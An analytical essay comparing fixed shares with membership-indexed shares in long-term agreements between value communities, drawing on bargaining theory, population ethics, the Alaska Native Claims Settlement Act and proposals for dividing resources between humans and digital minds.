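# Fixed shares and membership-indexed shares in agreements between communities with different values

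## The two kinds of agreement and a worked example

An agreement that divides something among several groups for a long time has to specify what happens to their shares when the groups change size. Lebanon's parliament has equal numbers of Christian and Muslim seats, whatever their shares of the population. The United States redistributes the seats of its House of Representatives among the states after every ten-year census, so a state that grows much faster than the rest gains seats. Groups that differ in what they value face the same choice, such as religious denominations, political movements, or people with opposed ideas of what a good far future would contain. A *value community* is a group whose members share values and which acts as one party to an agreement. Two value communities may not care much about the choice if their agreement lasts five years. Over centuries, one may grow tenfold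 while the other nearly disappears, and then the rule for adjusting their shares matters more than the initial split.

### Why divide the future by agreement

When communities with opposed values fight over the future, at the ballot box or with weapons, much of each side's effort cancels the other's. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes an alternative, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. They agree to send both sums to Oxfam, which they both support, and each thinks this is better than letting their donations cancel out. The planned donations need not be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each could redirect $1,000, leaving him $9,000 for gun control. Both parties must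 prefer the trade to the default (whatever would happen without a deal), since either can refuse.

Over a long future the gains could be much larger. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a society where most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. This works because limited resources can satisfy the majority. If both sides want as much as they can get, for uses that can't be combined, Forethought expects little gain over each side keeping its own resources. Threats could also undermine the gains, because a party can extort concessions by credibly threatening to produce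 whatever the other side most hates. A plain split may still be worth having if it avoids the losses of a conflict, and the size of each share matters most in that kind of split.

Most people who live under such an agreement will be born after it is made, so someone else has to negotiate for them, possibly an AI system. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a near future in which some AI agents act for individuals and others for groups or organisations, and warns that an unfair allocation among agents may lead to an unfair distribution among people. *Habermolt* (2026) reports on a public platform where AI agents already represent individuals on a small scale. Each agent learns its user's views in an interview and then deliberates while the user is away, and the user can inspect and correct the output at any time. A member who will be born in two hundred years cannot give an interview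 or correct the output, so the representative has to guess what that person would want or represent something other than a person.

The questionnaire in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) has separate items on how far people trust AI agents to represent individuals, communities, organisations, and ideologies or worldviews. An agent acting for a worldview would want the largest total for that worldview's aims, however many people held it, while an agent acting for the members, living and future, would want to know how much each of them gets. The two agents could therefore want different rules even when they represent the same side in a negotiation.

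### Definitions, formulas and the example

The *pool* is the income, territory, votes or offices that the agreement divides. A community's *share* is the fraction of the pool it receives, and its *per-head amount* is the amount it receives divided by its number of members. The *base date* is the date whose membership figures the parties use.

A *fixed share* is a constant, *s*. The parties set it when they make the agreement, and later changes in size leave it alone. A *membership-indexed share* (an indexed share, for short) is *n*/*N*, where *n* is the community's current number of members and *N* is the current number of members of all the communities together. If the pool is *P*, then:

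- under a fixed share the community receives *sP*, or *sP*/*n* a head
- under an indexed share it receives *nP*/*N*, or *P*/*N* a head

The second per-head formula no longer contains *n*, so under indexing everyone gets the same amount, whichever community they belong to. A member's amount under fixed shares depends on how many others share the same portion.

Suppose the pool is 100 units a year. Community A has 60 members and community B has 40, and their starting shares match these numbers. Later, A still has 60 members, but B has 120.

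| | A's portion | B's portion | Per head in A | Per head in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, either rule | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later, fixed shares | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Later, indexed shares | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The two rules give the same division on the first day. After that, they differ in who gets less as B grows. With fixed shares, only B's members get less, and each ends up with a third of what a member had at the start. With indexed shares, A's members get less too, and A loses 26.7 units a year although nothing about A has changed.

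This depends on the pool staying at 100 units, which is about right for land, galaxies or seats in a chamber but a poor assumption for income, because new members may work. If B's 80 extra members raised the pool to 180 units, indexing would give everybody 1.0 a head and A its old 60 units, so A would lose nothing. Fixed shares would give A 108 units, or 1.8 a head, and A's 48 extra units would all come from what B's new members had produced. The complaint that indexing makes A lose out when B grows is therefore strongest when people are dividing something that nobody produces.

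The starting shares need not follow headcount either. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of bargaining solutions from a short list of axioms. In these solutions, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent, α ≥ 0, which the axioms leave open. If the pool divides in proportion to bargaining power, α = 1 gives A and B their 60 and 40, α = 0 ignores size and gives them 50 each, and α = ½ gives roughly 55 and 45. In the model in *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo), size has no effect, and a group does better when it needs a larger supermajority of its own members to ratify the deal. So a community that wants a share proportional to its numbers can't rely on bargaining theory alone and has to argue for that share on other grounds, usually fairness between persons.

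Writers have proposed both kinds of share. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that the humans alive when advanced AI arrives should together control a significant fraction, for example 10%, of all accessible natural resources and wealth. This is close to a fixed share, since the figure does not depend on how numerous other minds become. Project Syndicate's *A Fair Deal on Climate Change* proposes an indexed share. The greenhouse gases that the world can safely emit would be divided equally per person, and each country would receive a quota based on its population and could sell what it doesn't use.

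### How membership changes

B could grow from 40 members to 120 through births exceeding deaths, people switching to its values, or copying. The table above is the same for births and copying but different for switching, because a switcher leaves one community to join another and the total doesn't change.

The first two both affect the size of religious groups. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* separates natural increase, which comes from a group's age structure, fertility and mortality, from movement into and out of religions. The two can have opposite effects. Pew's researchers attributed Islam's growth over that decade to natural increase, according to Middle East Eye's *Islam is world’s fastest-growing religion, new Pew study finds* (2025). People with no religion are older on average and have fewer children, yet their proportion of the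 world's population rose from 23.3% to 24.2%. Pew's explanation, quoted in Evangelical Focus' *A world with more Muslims and ‘nones’*, is that many people, mainly Christians, left their religion.

If 20 people move from A to B on the first day of the example, A has 40 members and B has 60. Indexed shares become 40 and 60, so everyone still has 1.0 per person. Fixed shares stay at 60 and 40, which gives A's remaining members 1.5 per person and B's members 0.67. Under fixed shares, then, the community losing support gets richer per person each time a member leaves. That looks odd if a share is meant to reflect support for a set of values, and it gives members of A who are wavering a material reason to stay.

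A convert also raises an indexed share more than a birth does. One birth in B takes it from 40 of 100 members to 41 of 101, which adds 0.59 units a year to its share. One convert from A takes it to 41 of 100, which adds a full unit. A community that wanted a larger share would gain more per person by recruiting from its rival than by raising children, even before counting the cost of raising a child.

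A community that grows by 2% a year takes about 55 years to go from 40 members to 120. A community of digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could grow faster by copying its members. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be reproduced quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a change that takes human populations centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime.

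### Dividing votes is different from dividing resources

A community with 40% of the land can use all of that land, but a community with 40% of the votes may get nothing. Under simple majority rule, A wins every contested vote at the start, by 60 votes to 40. If voting shares are fixed, A keeps winning even after B has grown to 120 members, and a third of the people outvote the other two thirds for as long as the agreement lasts. If voting shares follow membership, control passes to B when its sixty-first member arrives. The two members who take B from 59 to 61 therefore change who governs, although they raise B's indexed share of a territory only from 49.6% to 50.4%, which hardly anyone would notice.

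The parties also cannot keep the two kinds of pool separate for long, because voters make the rules about property. Forethought notes that a majority could ban activities that it cares little about and a minority values highly. Shulman and Bostrom similarly point out that if digital minds became an enormous supermajority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control transfer payments and the system of property itself. A fixed share of the land is therefore safe only as long as voters choose not to redistribute it. Peace agreements between ethnic groups often deal with this by adding protections to the shares. Juon (2020), a doctoral thesis on power-sharing and conflict, describes a "corporate" type that combines government quotas for named groups with vetoes for their representatives and some self-rule. A veto gives a minority much more power than its share of the votes alone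 would.

### Where the arguments come from

A brief search in late 2026 found no work that directly addresses whether value communities should fix their shares or index them to membership. Some writers on the far future assume an answer in passing. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* contains a toy model in which people bid for distant space resources after AI has transformed the economy, and each set of values ends up with resources in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Because the auction happens only once, this amounts to fixed shares set by a headcount on a base date, and groups that grow afterwards gain nothing. *Stratified Utopia*, a forum post about dividing the cosmos among value systems, assumes, as one of its four premises, that the first allocation persists.

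The closest existing debate is about the climate quotas described above. In *The natalist bias of pollution control*, de la Croix and Gosseries (2012) review the objection that per-person emission rights reward countries for population growth. They also list repairs others have suggested, such as using population figures from a fixed historical date or from some years back, which are early examples of rules between the two pure kinds. They think the reward is probably negligible, because extra people are likely to cost a country more than the extra quota is worth. They worry instead that a cap on pollution makes work pay less, which reduces the income people give up to have children. Countries are only a rough stand-in for value communities, though, because persuading someone can make them a member of a value community but not a citizen of a country.

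Economists who study fair division have treated the arithmetic more abstractly. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* adds to the usual axioms a requirement about how a division should respond when the number of claimants changes. Such requirements are based on solidarity, the idea that when newcomers arrive and the supply doesn't grow, the people already there should bear the change together. Indexed shares do this for persons, since everyone in the example falls from 1.0 to 0.56. Under fixed shares, A's members lose nothing. Whether that violates solidarity depends on whether the claimants are persons or communities, and the parties can't settle that from the axioms. The rest of the material comes from political philosophy, work on digital minds, and the history of power-sharing, apportionment and public funding.

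Supporters of fixed and indexed shares can accept every number in the table and still disagree, starting with what a share is for. If a share exists to give a set of values the resources it is owed, B's 80 new members have no obvious claim on A. But if it exists to support the people who live on it, the gap between 0.33 per person in B and 1.0 in A needs to be justified, especially as the new members did not choose which community to be born into.

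They also disagree about whether communities would have children, recruit or copy minds to gain a larger share, and whether competing for size would use up much of the pool. Under indexing, B's forty-first member brings B 0.59 units a year, all of it from A, whereas under fixed shares an extra member brings B nothing. A fixed share needs at most one headcount, while an indexed share needs a new one every time the parties recalculate, carried out among people who know what each name on the list is worth. For some value communities it is also hard to say who belongs at all. Either rule can give one party a reason to leave the agreement. Under indexing, A signed for 60 units and now receives 33.3, while under fixed shares B has two thirds of the people but only 40% of the pool.

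## The case for fixed shares

Fixed shares give communities no incentive to add members just to claim more of the pool. When shares are indexed to membership, a community has a reason to add members even if it doesn't otherwise want them, and its rivals then have a reason to keep up. Raising and supporting members takes resources, so the communities can use up much of the pool competing to grow while their relative shares hardly change.

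### The growth incentive

The *growth incentive* is what a community gains under the agreement by adding one more member. Under fixed shares it is zero. Under indexing, a community with *n* of the *N* members goes from *n*/*N* to (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1), and the difference is

(*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) − *n*/*N* = (*N* − *n*)/(*N*(*N* + 1)).

Under membership-indexed shares, B gains 60/10,100 of the pool from one new member at the start of the example, which is the 0.59 units a year mentioned earlier. A gains 40/10,100, or 0.40 units. The smaller community gains more from each new member because more of the pool belongs to others.

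Suppose that *k* communities of equal size share a pool of *R* units a year, and that each member requires *c* units a year.

1. When *N* is large, *N* + 1 is close to *N*, so one more member brings a community about *R*(*N* − *n*)/*N*² units a year.
2. The community keeps adding members while this exceeds *c*, and stops when *R*(*N* − *n*)/*N*² = *c*.
3. Equal communities each have *n* = *N*/*k* members, so *N* − *n* = *N*(*k* − 1)/*k*. Putting this into the previous line gives *R*(*k* − 1)/(*kN*) = *c*.
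4. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives *cN* = *R*(*k* − 1)/*k*.

The left side is the communities' total spending on members. Two communities spend half the pool, five spend 80% and ten spend 90%, yet they still end up with equal shares. Economists call this kind of rivalry a Tullock contest. Because *c* doesn't appear on the right side, if the cost of a member falls to a tenth, the communities have ten times as many members and spend just as much.

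In the example, suppose A starts with 60 members and B with 40, and each added member requires 0.25 units a year. A and B then grow to 100 members each.

| | Fixed shares | Indexed shares, after the race |
|---|---|---|
| A's portion | 60 | 50 |
| A's spending on added members | 0 | 10 |
| What A has left | 60 | 40 |
| B's portion | 40 | 50 |
| B's spending on added members | 0 | 15 |
| What B has left | 40 | 35 |

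Even B would have done better with fixed shares, since it spent 15 units to gain 10. (The race costs 25 units rather than half the pool because the formula also counts the cost of the 100 people who were already members.) But if a member costs 0.5 units, A has no reason to grow, B stops at 50 members, and B ends up 0.45 units ahead while A loses 5.45.

But if A needs one unit of resources to produce a member and B needs a tenth of a unit, the same method gives B 91% of the pool. The division then depends on who can produce members with the fewest resources, which has nothing to do with how good anyone's values are or how many people held them at the start. Bostrom and Shulman have a similar worry about unregulated evolution among digital minds, where "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run" could override the values of today's governments and electorates.

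All of this assumes that communities want members only for the weight they add, that new members add nothing to the pool, and that each community acts as a unit. Ordinary families don't. If B divides its portion equally, its forty-first member lowers everybody's amount from 1.0 to 0.99, so B's other members lose slightly from the birth even though B's total goes up. The race happens only if somebody cares about the total, such as an agent negotiating for a worldview, or leaders who spend the portion on shared aims.

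The child's own family may gain, since a parent who controls the child's amount goes from 1.0 units to 1.98 under indexing. Under fixed shares, the same household would still get 1.95. Fixed shares therefore remove the community's reason to grow but leave the family's reason almost unchanged, unless the community also changes how it divides its own portion.

### Who should pay for new members

Someone could favour fixed shares even if no community ever grew to gain a larger share, because under them each community provides for its new members from its own share. Political philosophers have argued about the same issue within a single society, where every child grows up to claim a fair share of what there is to divide. Serena Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, illustrates it with a pool of 60 units and two people who hold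 30 each. One of them has a child. If everyone contributes to the child's share, all three have 20, and a grandchild brings everyone down to 15. If the parent alone provides it, the other adult keeps 30, the child gets 30, and the parent has nothing left.

The view that the parent should pay is called Parental Provision. Olsaretti lists among its defenders Bruce Ackerman, Eric Rakowski (*Equal Justice*), Hillel Steiner, Peter Vallentyne, and Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, who named the view in their work on equality and procreation. The defenders' argument is about responsibility. Steiner and Vallentyne imagine two adults with 30 units each, one of whom uses up 20. He can't then demand an equal split of the remaining 40, because his right was to an equal share at the start and he has already used part of it. They think the same reasoning applies to someone who deliberately creates another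 claimant.

Parents might answer that having children is more valuable than other ways of using resources. Defenders of Parental Provision rule this out, since claims of justice shouldn't rest on ideas of the good life that some reasonable people reject. This reply is more convincing between value communities than within one society, because the communities may disagree about how many people there should be. Indexing would then make the side that wants fewer people give up resources to support more of them.

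*Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (Vallentyne 2002) supports the view with an extreme case in which someone clones millions of offspring whose lives are barely worth living. The offspring have the same claim to equality as anyone else, so if other people have to meet it, everybody ends up poor. Vallentyne finds it grossly implausible that anyone may do this, and concludes that creators must cover the costs their offspring impose on others. In a similar case from Shulman and Bostrom, people can make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would respond with limits, such as a quota of permits or a bond that prospective parents post to meet the child's needs. They also suggest that a person who duplicates himself might have to share his vote with the duplicates, which amounts to a fixed share for a community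 that started with one member.

Parental Provision allows population growth. Ackerman, whom Olsaretti quotes, describes a spaceship with a million people and a million grains of manna. The passengers may have two million children if they invest enough to have two million grains by the time the children come of age. Likewise, B can grow to 120 members under fixed shares without anyone in B becoming poorer, if it triples what its 40 units produce.

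John Rawls's argument about whole peoples is a closer match for communities than an argument about parents. In Olsaretti's summary, two peoples start with equal resources and equal populations. One encourages women to take paid work, has small families and stops growing, while the other supports large families and grows fast. The first becomes richer per person, and Rawls thinks it would be unjust to make it transfer wealth to the second. Similarly, India's government in the 1970s did not want states that had slowed their population growth to lose parliamentary seats. Olsaretti rejects Parental Provision for individuals but says that her criticism doesn't straightforwardly extend to Rawls's argument.

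Even so, the idea of responsibility applies less well to communities than to parents. A childless member of B falls from 1.0 to 0.33 along with everyone else in B. Fixed shares apply Parental Provision between communities but not within them. To be consistent, B would also have to make its own parents provide for their children from their own shares.

A further problem is that poor parents would find the costs hardest to meet. Vallentyne replies that people who became poor through their own choices have no complaint, while people who started with worse prospects have a claim to help for that reason, which should offset the burden. The equivalent for communities is to correct an unfair starting share when they sign the agreement. The fairness of fixed shares therefore depends on the base date. If B was small that year because A had persecuted it, freezing the shares would preserve the effect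 of the persecution.

### Communities that expect to become small minorities

A community that expects others to outgrow it has a simpler reason to want a fixed share, because under indexing its share would shrink with no lower limit. Humans who share a world with digital minds could be an extreme case. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose three levels of minimum allocation, each with a weaker case than the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, the second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and the third is the 10% for existing humans mentioned earlier, broadly distributed. They add that past generations might deserve more than 1% of humanity's allocation, because people can still carry out the wishes of the dead.

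The 10% minimum is about 12,500 times larger than a quadrillionth each for eight billion people, which comes to 0.0008% of the total. Only the 10% is a fixed share. The quadrillionth is promised to each person, so the total promised grows with the population, and a quadrillion people would use up everything. Such a promise therefore needs a base date or some other limit on who counts as everybody.

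Shulman and Bostrom show that such protection could require very few resources. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to "super-beneficiaries" (digital minds that get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans do), and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. To a total utilitarian, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as humans getting everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01% of it would be a fortune. Suppose the alternative is an even chance of either side taking everything, and each side values the other's victory at nothing. Each then expects half the value of its ideal outcome, so both do much better with the compromise.

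The compromise works only if the share is fixed. With eight billion humans, an indexed share equals 0.01% when there are 80 trillion digital minds. Humans would prefer indexing while there are fewer digital minds than that, but their indexed share keeps falling as the number grows. Equal amounts per head would also hurt humans in particular, because a human body is likely to cost more to keep alive than a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a universal basic income paid equally to a fast-growing digital population would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

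It's harder to say why digital minds, once they are the majority, should accept a fixed share for humans. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They defend the arrangement as a practical compromise that may not be ideal in moral theory, and compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also think it would help if the digital minds endorsed it. But societies usually support such minorities according to their needs, without promising them a constant fraction of everything, so the comparison is a better argument for a guaranteed minimum than for a fixed share.

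The case for a fixed share also depends on its size. A guarantee of 0.01% takes almost nothing from the majority, but in the worked example A keeps 60% of the pool with a third of the people, which leaves far less for each of B's members. The need to protect small minorities is a good argument for small fixed shares, but it does little to justify freezing whatever division exists on the base date.

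### Growth for its own sake, and children who did not choose

Many communities want children for reasons unrelated to shares, and the children presumably value their own lives. *What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) raises the possibility that parents are carrying out a duty to "be fruitful, and multiply" that falls on each generation as a whole. If so, people without children owe something towards the cost of raising them, even where a new child leaves everyone else with less.

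Supporters of fixed shares can reply that A may not recognise any such duty, and that B remains free to grow at its own expense. The derivation can also allow for a community that values each member at *v* units a year for the member's own sake. Its net cost per member is then *c* − *v*, which replaces *c* in the steps above. As long as *v* is smaller than *c*, two communities still add members until the net loss, as they themselves count it, equals half the pool, but they end up with more members. If *v* is at least as large as *c*, the community would want to grow under either rule, and indexing mainly shifts the cost to its neighbours. But *v* includes only the value that the community itself places on its members. Someone who thinks that additional happy lives make the world better would subtract their value from the loss, and might find no loss left.

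Children don't choose their community either, so B's new members can complain about getting less than A's. Vallentyne agrees that children shouldn't bear the cost of their own existence and says that their creators should, but this does little for a child whose creators have nothing left. Olsaretti notes that defenders of Parental Provision can accept a backup duty, which requires other people to provide when parents can't.

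Olsaretti thinks this still gets the obligations wrong. On this view, each person would ideally have a claim to a fair share only against her own parents, and citizens would owe one another nothing as a matter of egalitarian justice. People without children could use up natural resources without doing anything wrong, since future people would be someone else's responsibility. By the same reasoning, A would owe B's grandchildren nothing. Olsaretti also objects, separately, that children benefit everyone when the pool consists of what people produce.

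Communities with different values may not see each other as fellow citizens, and may have signed an agreement because they wanted to live apart. This is a decent argument for fixed shares between communities in different galaxies, but a weak one for communities that share a state, a labour market and courts. Once the parties accept a backup duty, which requires one community to give something up when the other's members become poor enough, their shares are no longer purely fixed.

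### Thinning portions and the Alaska settlement

Under fixed shares, B's per-head amount falls as long as B grows. At 2% a year, B would grow from 120 members to about 360 in another 55 years, and each would get 0.11 units, a ninth of the original amount.

Alaska has had a version of this problem since 1971. Oil companies wanted to build a pipeline across the state, so settling the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples became urgent. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair, 2016) explains the resulting law, the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA). Congress extinguished the claims and transferred $962.5 million and 44 million acres to new Native-owned regional and village corporations. Natives alive on December 18, 1971 could enrol for 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents got another 100 in a village corporation. Because Congress was settling a legal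 claim, it gave no shares to people born later, who could get them only by inheritance or gift.

The law also contains a fixed share between communities. The twelve regional corporations must divide 70% of their revenue from timber and subsurface resources among themselves in proportion to their original enrolment. Under *Title 43* of the U.S. Code, issuing new stock does not change that division, so a corporation that doubles its number of shareholders does not get a larger share of the common revenue. Each region was to consist, as far as practicable, of people with a common heritage and common interests, so the corporations are a rough stand-in for communities with different values.

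The *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988) let each corporation's shareholders decide whether to issue stock to Natives born after the cutoff. The new stock was capped at 100 shares a person, and a corporation could cancel it when the holder died. A 1992 amendment extended the option to descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry. By Blair's count, shareholders of six of the twelve regional corporations have voted to admit people born after 1971, although doing so doesn't increase their corporation's share under the revenue formula. A fixed share therefore doesn't stop a community from admitting members it wants for other reasons.

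Village corporations have been much slower to issue new shares. Only about half a dozen of more than 150 had done so by late 2021, according to Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021). The process is expensive, and shareholders who approve it are usually voting to cut their own dividends. At Afognak, whose shareholders have roots in the Kodiak region, 100 shares pay about $20,000 a year. Doubling the number of shares would halve that unless profits grew.

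Gerad Godfrey, a former Afognak board member, opposes issuing new shares. He told Alaska Public Media that the original shareholders gave up early timber dividends to build the business that now pays so well, while their cousins in another corporation were buying outboard motors and four-wheelers. This is close to Ackerman's point about manna, that people who invest should be able to keep the return for their own successors. Godfrey was born in 1972, missed the cutoff by a year, and later inherited some of his grandmother's shares.

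Justin Gatten inherited 10 shares in the village corporation at Utqiagvik, on Alaska's northern coast, where he rents an old quonset hut with his wife and four children. The corporation received 340 square miles around the town, but it offers homesites only to its original shareholders. Gatten says he is grateful to them but thinks everyone should get some of the benefits. Shares can also give the later-born a role in running a corporation. Hallie Bissett, who runs the village corporations' association, has three shares in a regional corporation. They sometimes pay her $20 a quarter, and they were enough for her to win a seat on its board.

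Some corporations have reduced the cost of admitting new members. Doyon, a regional corporation in the interior, issues 30 shares at birth and 70 more at age 18. Kuukpik, on the North Slope, gave new members 50 shares to start and adds five a year for a decade. When shareholders of Sealaska, in the southeast, voted to admit descendants in 2007, they also approved an extra 100 non-voting shares for elders, to protect their dividends. Blair notes that the total stays down when stock returns to the corporation at its holder's death. The corporation can then reissue that stock to someone younger.

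The regional corporations fought in court over the revenue formula during the 1970s and settled in 1982. The dispute about people born after the cutoff is mostly within the corporations, and sometimes within families. No other region has to pay when a corporation admits its shareholders' grandchildren, so the people who vote on admission are the ones whose dividends would fall.

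## The case for membership-indexed shares

Supporters of indexing think that claims to resources belong to individuals, and that a community has only the claims of its members. On this view, if B has 120 members and A has 60, B should receive twice as much as A. Two arguments that rely less on fairness are that bargaining theory gives some support to shares proportional to membership, and that indexing can make a deal possible when communities disagree about which of them will grow.

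### Equal claims for people born later

Two children are born on the same day, long after the agreement, one in A and one in B. Once B has grown to 120 members, fixed shares give the child in A three times as much as the child in B. Anyone defending the gap has to point to things other people did, such as how many children B's families had or how well A's negotiators chose the base date. Under indexing, both children get the same amount, and it doesn't matter when anyone was born.

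With membership-indexed shares, the parties don't have to decide whether people who don't exist yet have claims today. A community receives nothing for future members until they are alive, and by then hardly anyone doubts that they have claims.

New Zealand applies this reasoning to votes. The Electoral Commission's *Boundary Review 2025* (2025) explains that officials redraw electorates after each census so that each has about the same number of people and everyone is equally represented. Few people would say that a voter should count for less because her district was empty when officials first drew the map. Property is a harder case, because most societies let families inherit very different amounts and never recalculate. Supporters of indexing can answer that inheritance usually passes on something somebody made or bought, whereas nobody in A made the land or the galaxies. But A's complaint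 about losing out is also strongest for pools that nobody produced.

If persons hold the claims, though, it's not obvious why the agreement should give shares to communities at all. B's leaders could spend half of B's portion on a cathedral that most members don't want, leaving them 0.28 units each to live on while A's members get 0.56. An index equalises the average share between communities, but not what members receive within them. The parties could pay income directly to each person instead. Territory and offices are difficult to divide among individuals, so for those an index is probably as close to equal treatment as the parties can get.

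Supporters also need to answer the view that people who create new claimants should pay for them. *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* separates the cost of raising a child to independence from the costs that person then adds as an adult member of society. The parties could agree that B pays for its own nurseries and schools, but that a thirty-year-old in B has the same claim on the pool as one in A.

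### Children who benefit everyone

A different answer is that children benefit people other than their parents, so those people should help pay for them. The economist Nancy Folbre compares children to public goods, which benefit people whether or not they paid. *Are Children Public Goods?* (Kimberly 2005) explains the argument that parents bear most of the costs of raising children, who grow up to work and pay taxes, and that people who contributed little time or money free-ride on the parents' labour.

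Critics reply that we don't usually owe anything for benefits we never asked for and can't avoid. If my neighbour plants a garden because she likes gardening, I don't owe her anything for it. Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, sees some merit in the public goods argument but prefers one about what she calls socialised goods, which looks at what institutions do with the benefits. A state pension takes part of what today's workers earn and pays it to everyone who is old, including people who raised no children. On her view, a society that has arranged to share the benefits of children in this way should share the costs too.

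This applies well to a fixed share of income. In the earlier case where B's 80 extra members enlarged the pool, A's portion rose from 60 units to 108, because the agreement entitles A to 60% of whatever B's children produce. If A wants that income, it can hardly say that the children are B's private business.

But the argument may support less than full indexing. Suppose that raising those 80 people costs B 40 units a year. If A takes 60% of what they produce, it should perhaps bear 60% of the cost, or 24 units, which would leave it with 84. Indexing takes back all 48 units and leaves A with 60. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, notes that political theorists had asked who should share the costs of children but not how much they should contribute, which is most of what communities need to know when choosing a rule.

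Critics also object that the socialised goods argument relies on an implausible version of fair play, the principle that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their part in it. This is less of a problem between communities, because A signed the agreement and knowingly accepted the benefit.

A's better reply is that B's children may not benefit A. If the pool is land, the children add nothing to it. They will also vote and campaign, possibly for things that A finds abhorrent. *Children as negative externalities?* (Olsaretti 2017) examines the description of children as a burden on outsiders. That description may fit two communities with opposed values better than it fits neighbours in one country. One starting point of *Justice and the costs of children* (Olsaretti 2015) is that any society depends on people having and rearing children, but A can usually rely on its own children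 for this.

The case for indexing should rest on equal claims as well as benefits, because the equal-claims argument also covers people who are of no use to anyone else.

### What bargaining theory supports

The standard model of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each party attaches a utility to every possible deal and to the outcome if talks fail, and the Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over no deal. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists the four axioms from which Nash derived it:

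- Changing the scale on which a party measures its utility doesn't change the deal.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- No other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Suppose failure leaves both communities with nothing, and utility is linear in resources, so the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. If A gets *x* units, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 50. A's extra 20 members do not affect the result, because the model has only two bargainers.

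Weighted versions drop the requirement of identical treatment and raise each party's gain to a power. Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten with proposing them in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed where such weights could come from, by replacing each party with a number of identical copies. For A and B it works like this:

1. Sixty identical bargainers take A's place and forty take B's. All hundred must consent, and none has any special weight.
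2. The ordinary Nash solution for a hundred people maximises the product of a hundred gains. Everyone in A gains the same amount, *u*, and everyone in B gains *v*, so the product is *u*⁶⁰*v*⁴⁰.
3. The deal that maximises this also maximises its hundredth root, *u*^0.6 × *v*^0.4. These are the weights 60 and 40.
4. With linear utility, the parties maximise *x*^0.6 × (100 − *x*)^0.4. At the maximum, 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(100 − *x*), so *x* = 60.

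A's share is the same whether its members each enjoy the whole portion, as they might a park, or divide it into sixty parts, because dividing by 60 only changes the scale of their utility. This result matches the α = 1 case in Chae and Moulin's family of solutions, but here the exponent comes from counting the people who each have to agree.

Even when headcount sets the weights, the shares can differ from those weights. If A could hold 30 units without a deal and B could hold 10, the weights would apply only to the other 60 units, and A would get 66 in total. If instead A's utility rose with the square root of its resources while B's stayed linear, A would get about 43.

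More importantly, Kalai's copies represent people who must consent to the deal when it is signed. B's 80 later members don't exist yet, so they can't refuse it. The theorem therefore supports shares of 60 and 40 at the signing. Both rules start with those shares, so the theorem doesn't favor either one.

If the later members are included in the bargaining, the same calculation produces the indexed shares. With 60 people from A and 120 from B dividing the later year's pool, A gets 33.3 and B gets 66.7. But including them assumes that future people are entitled to take part, which is the equal-claims argument again. The number of bargainers also depends on the agreement, since B might have 120 members under indexing and only 70 under fixed shares. Nash's model takes the list of bargainers as given, so it can't choose between agreements that would produce different lists.

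### When both sides expect to grow

Communities may also disagree about their future sizes. Suppose two communities each expect to make up 60% of the later population, and neither will sign for less than 60 units from a pool of 100. No fixed split can satisfy both, because that would take 120 units. If shares are indexed to membership, each community expects to receive 60 units, so both sign.

Negotiation researchers call this a contingent contract, one whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, in *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, advises negotiators to set out what each side thinks will happen, negotiate terms for each scenario, and write both into the contract. An index does this with one formula, *n*/*N*, which covers every possible headcount. It can also help reveal bluffing, because a community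 that believes its own growth forecast should be happy to accept payment by headcount. If it hesitates, it may be exaggerating its prospects to get a bigger portion.

More generally, let *a* be the fraction of the future population that A expects to be, and *b* the fraction that B expects to be. If both care only about the number of units they expect:

- When *a* + *b* is more than 1, no fixed split gives both sides as much as they expect from an index.
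- When *a* + *b* is less than 1, some fixed split gives both sides more than they expect from an index.
- When *a* + *b* is exactly 1, a fixed split of *a* and *b* is worth the same to both as an index.

Two communities that each expect to shrink to 40% should therefore prefer fixed shares. A fixed even split gives each of them 50 units, ten more than it expects from indexed shares.

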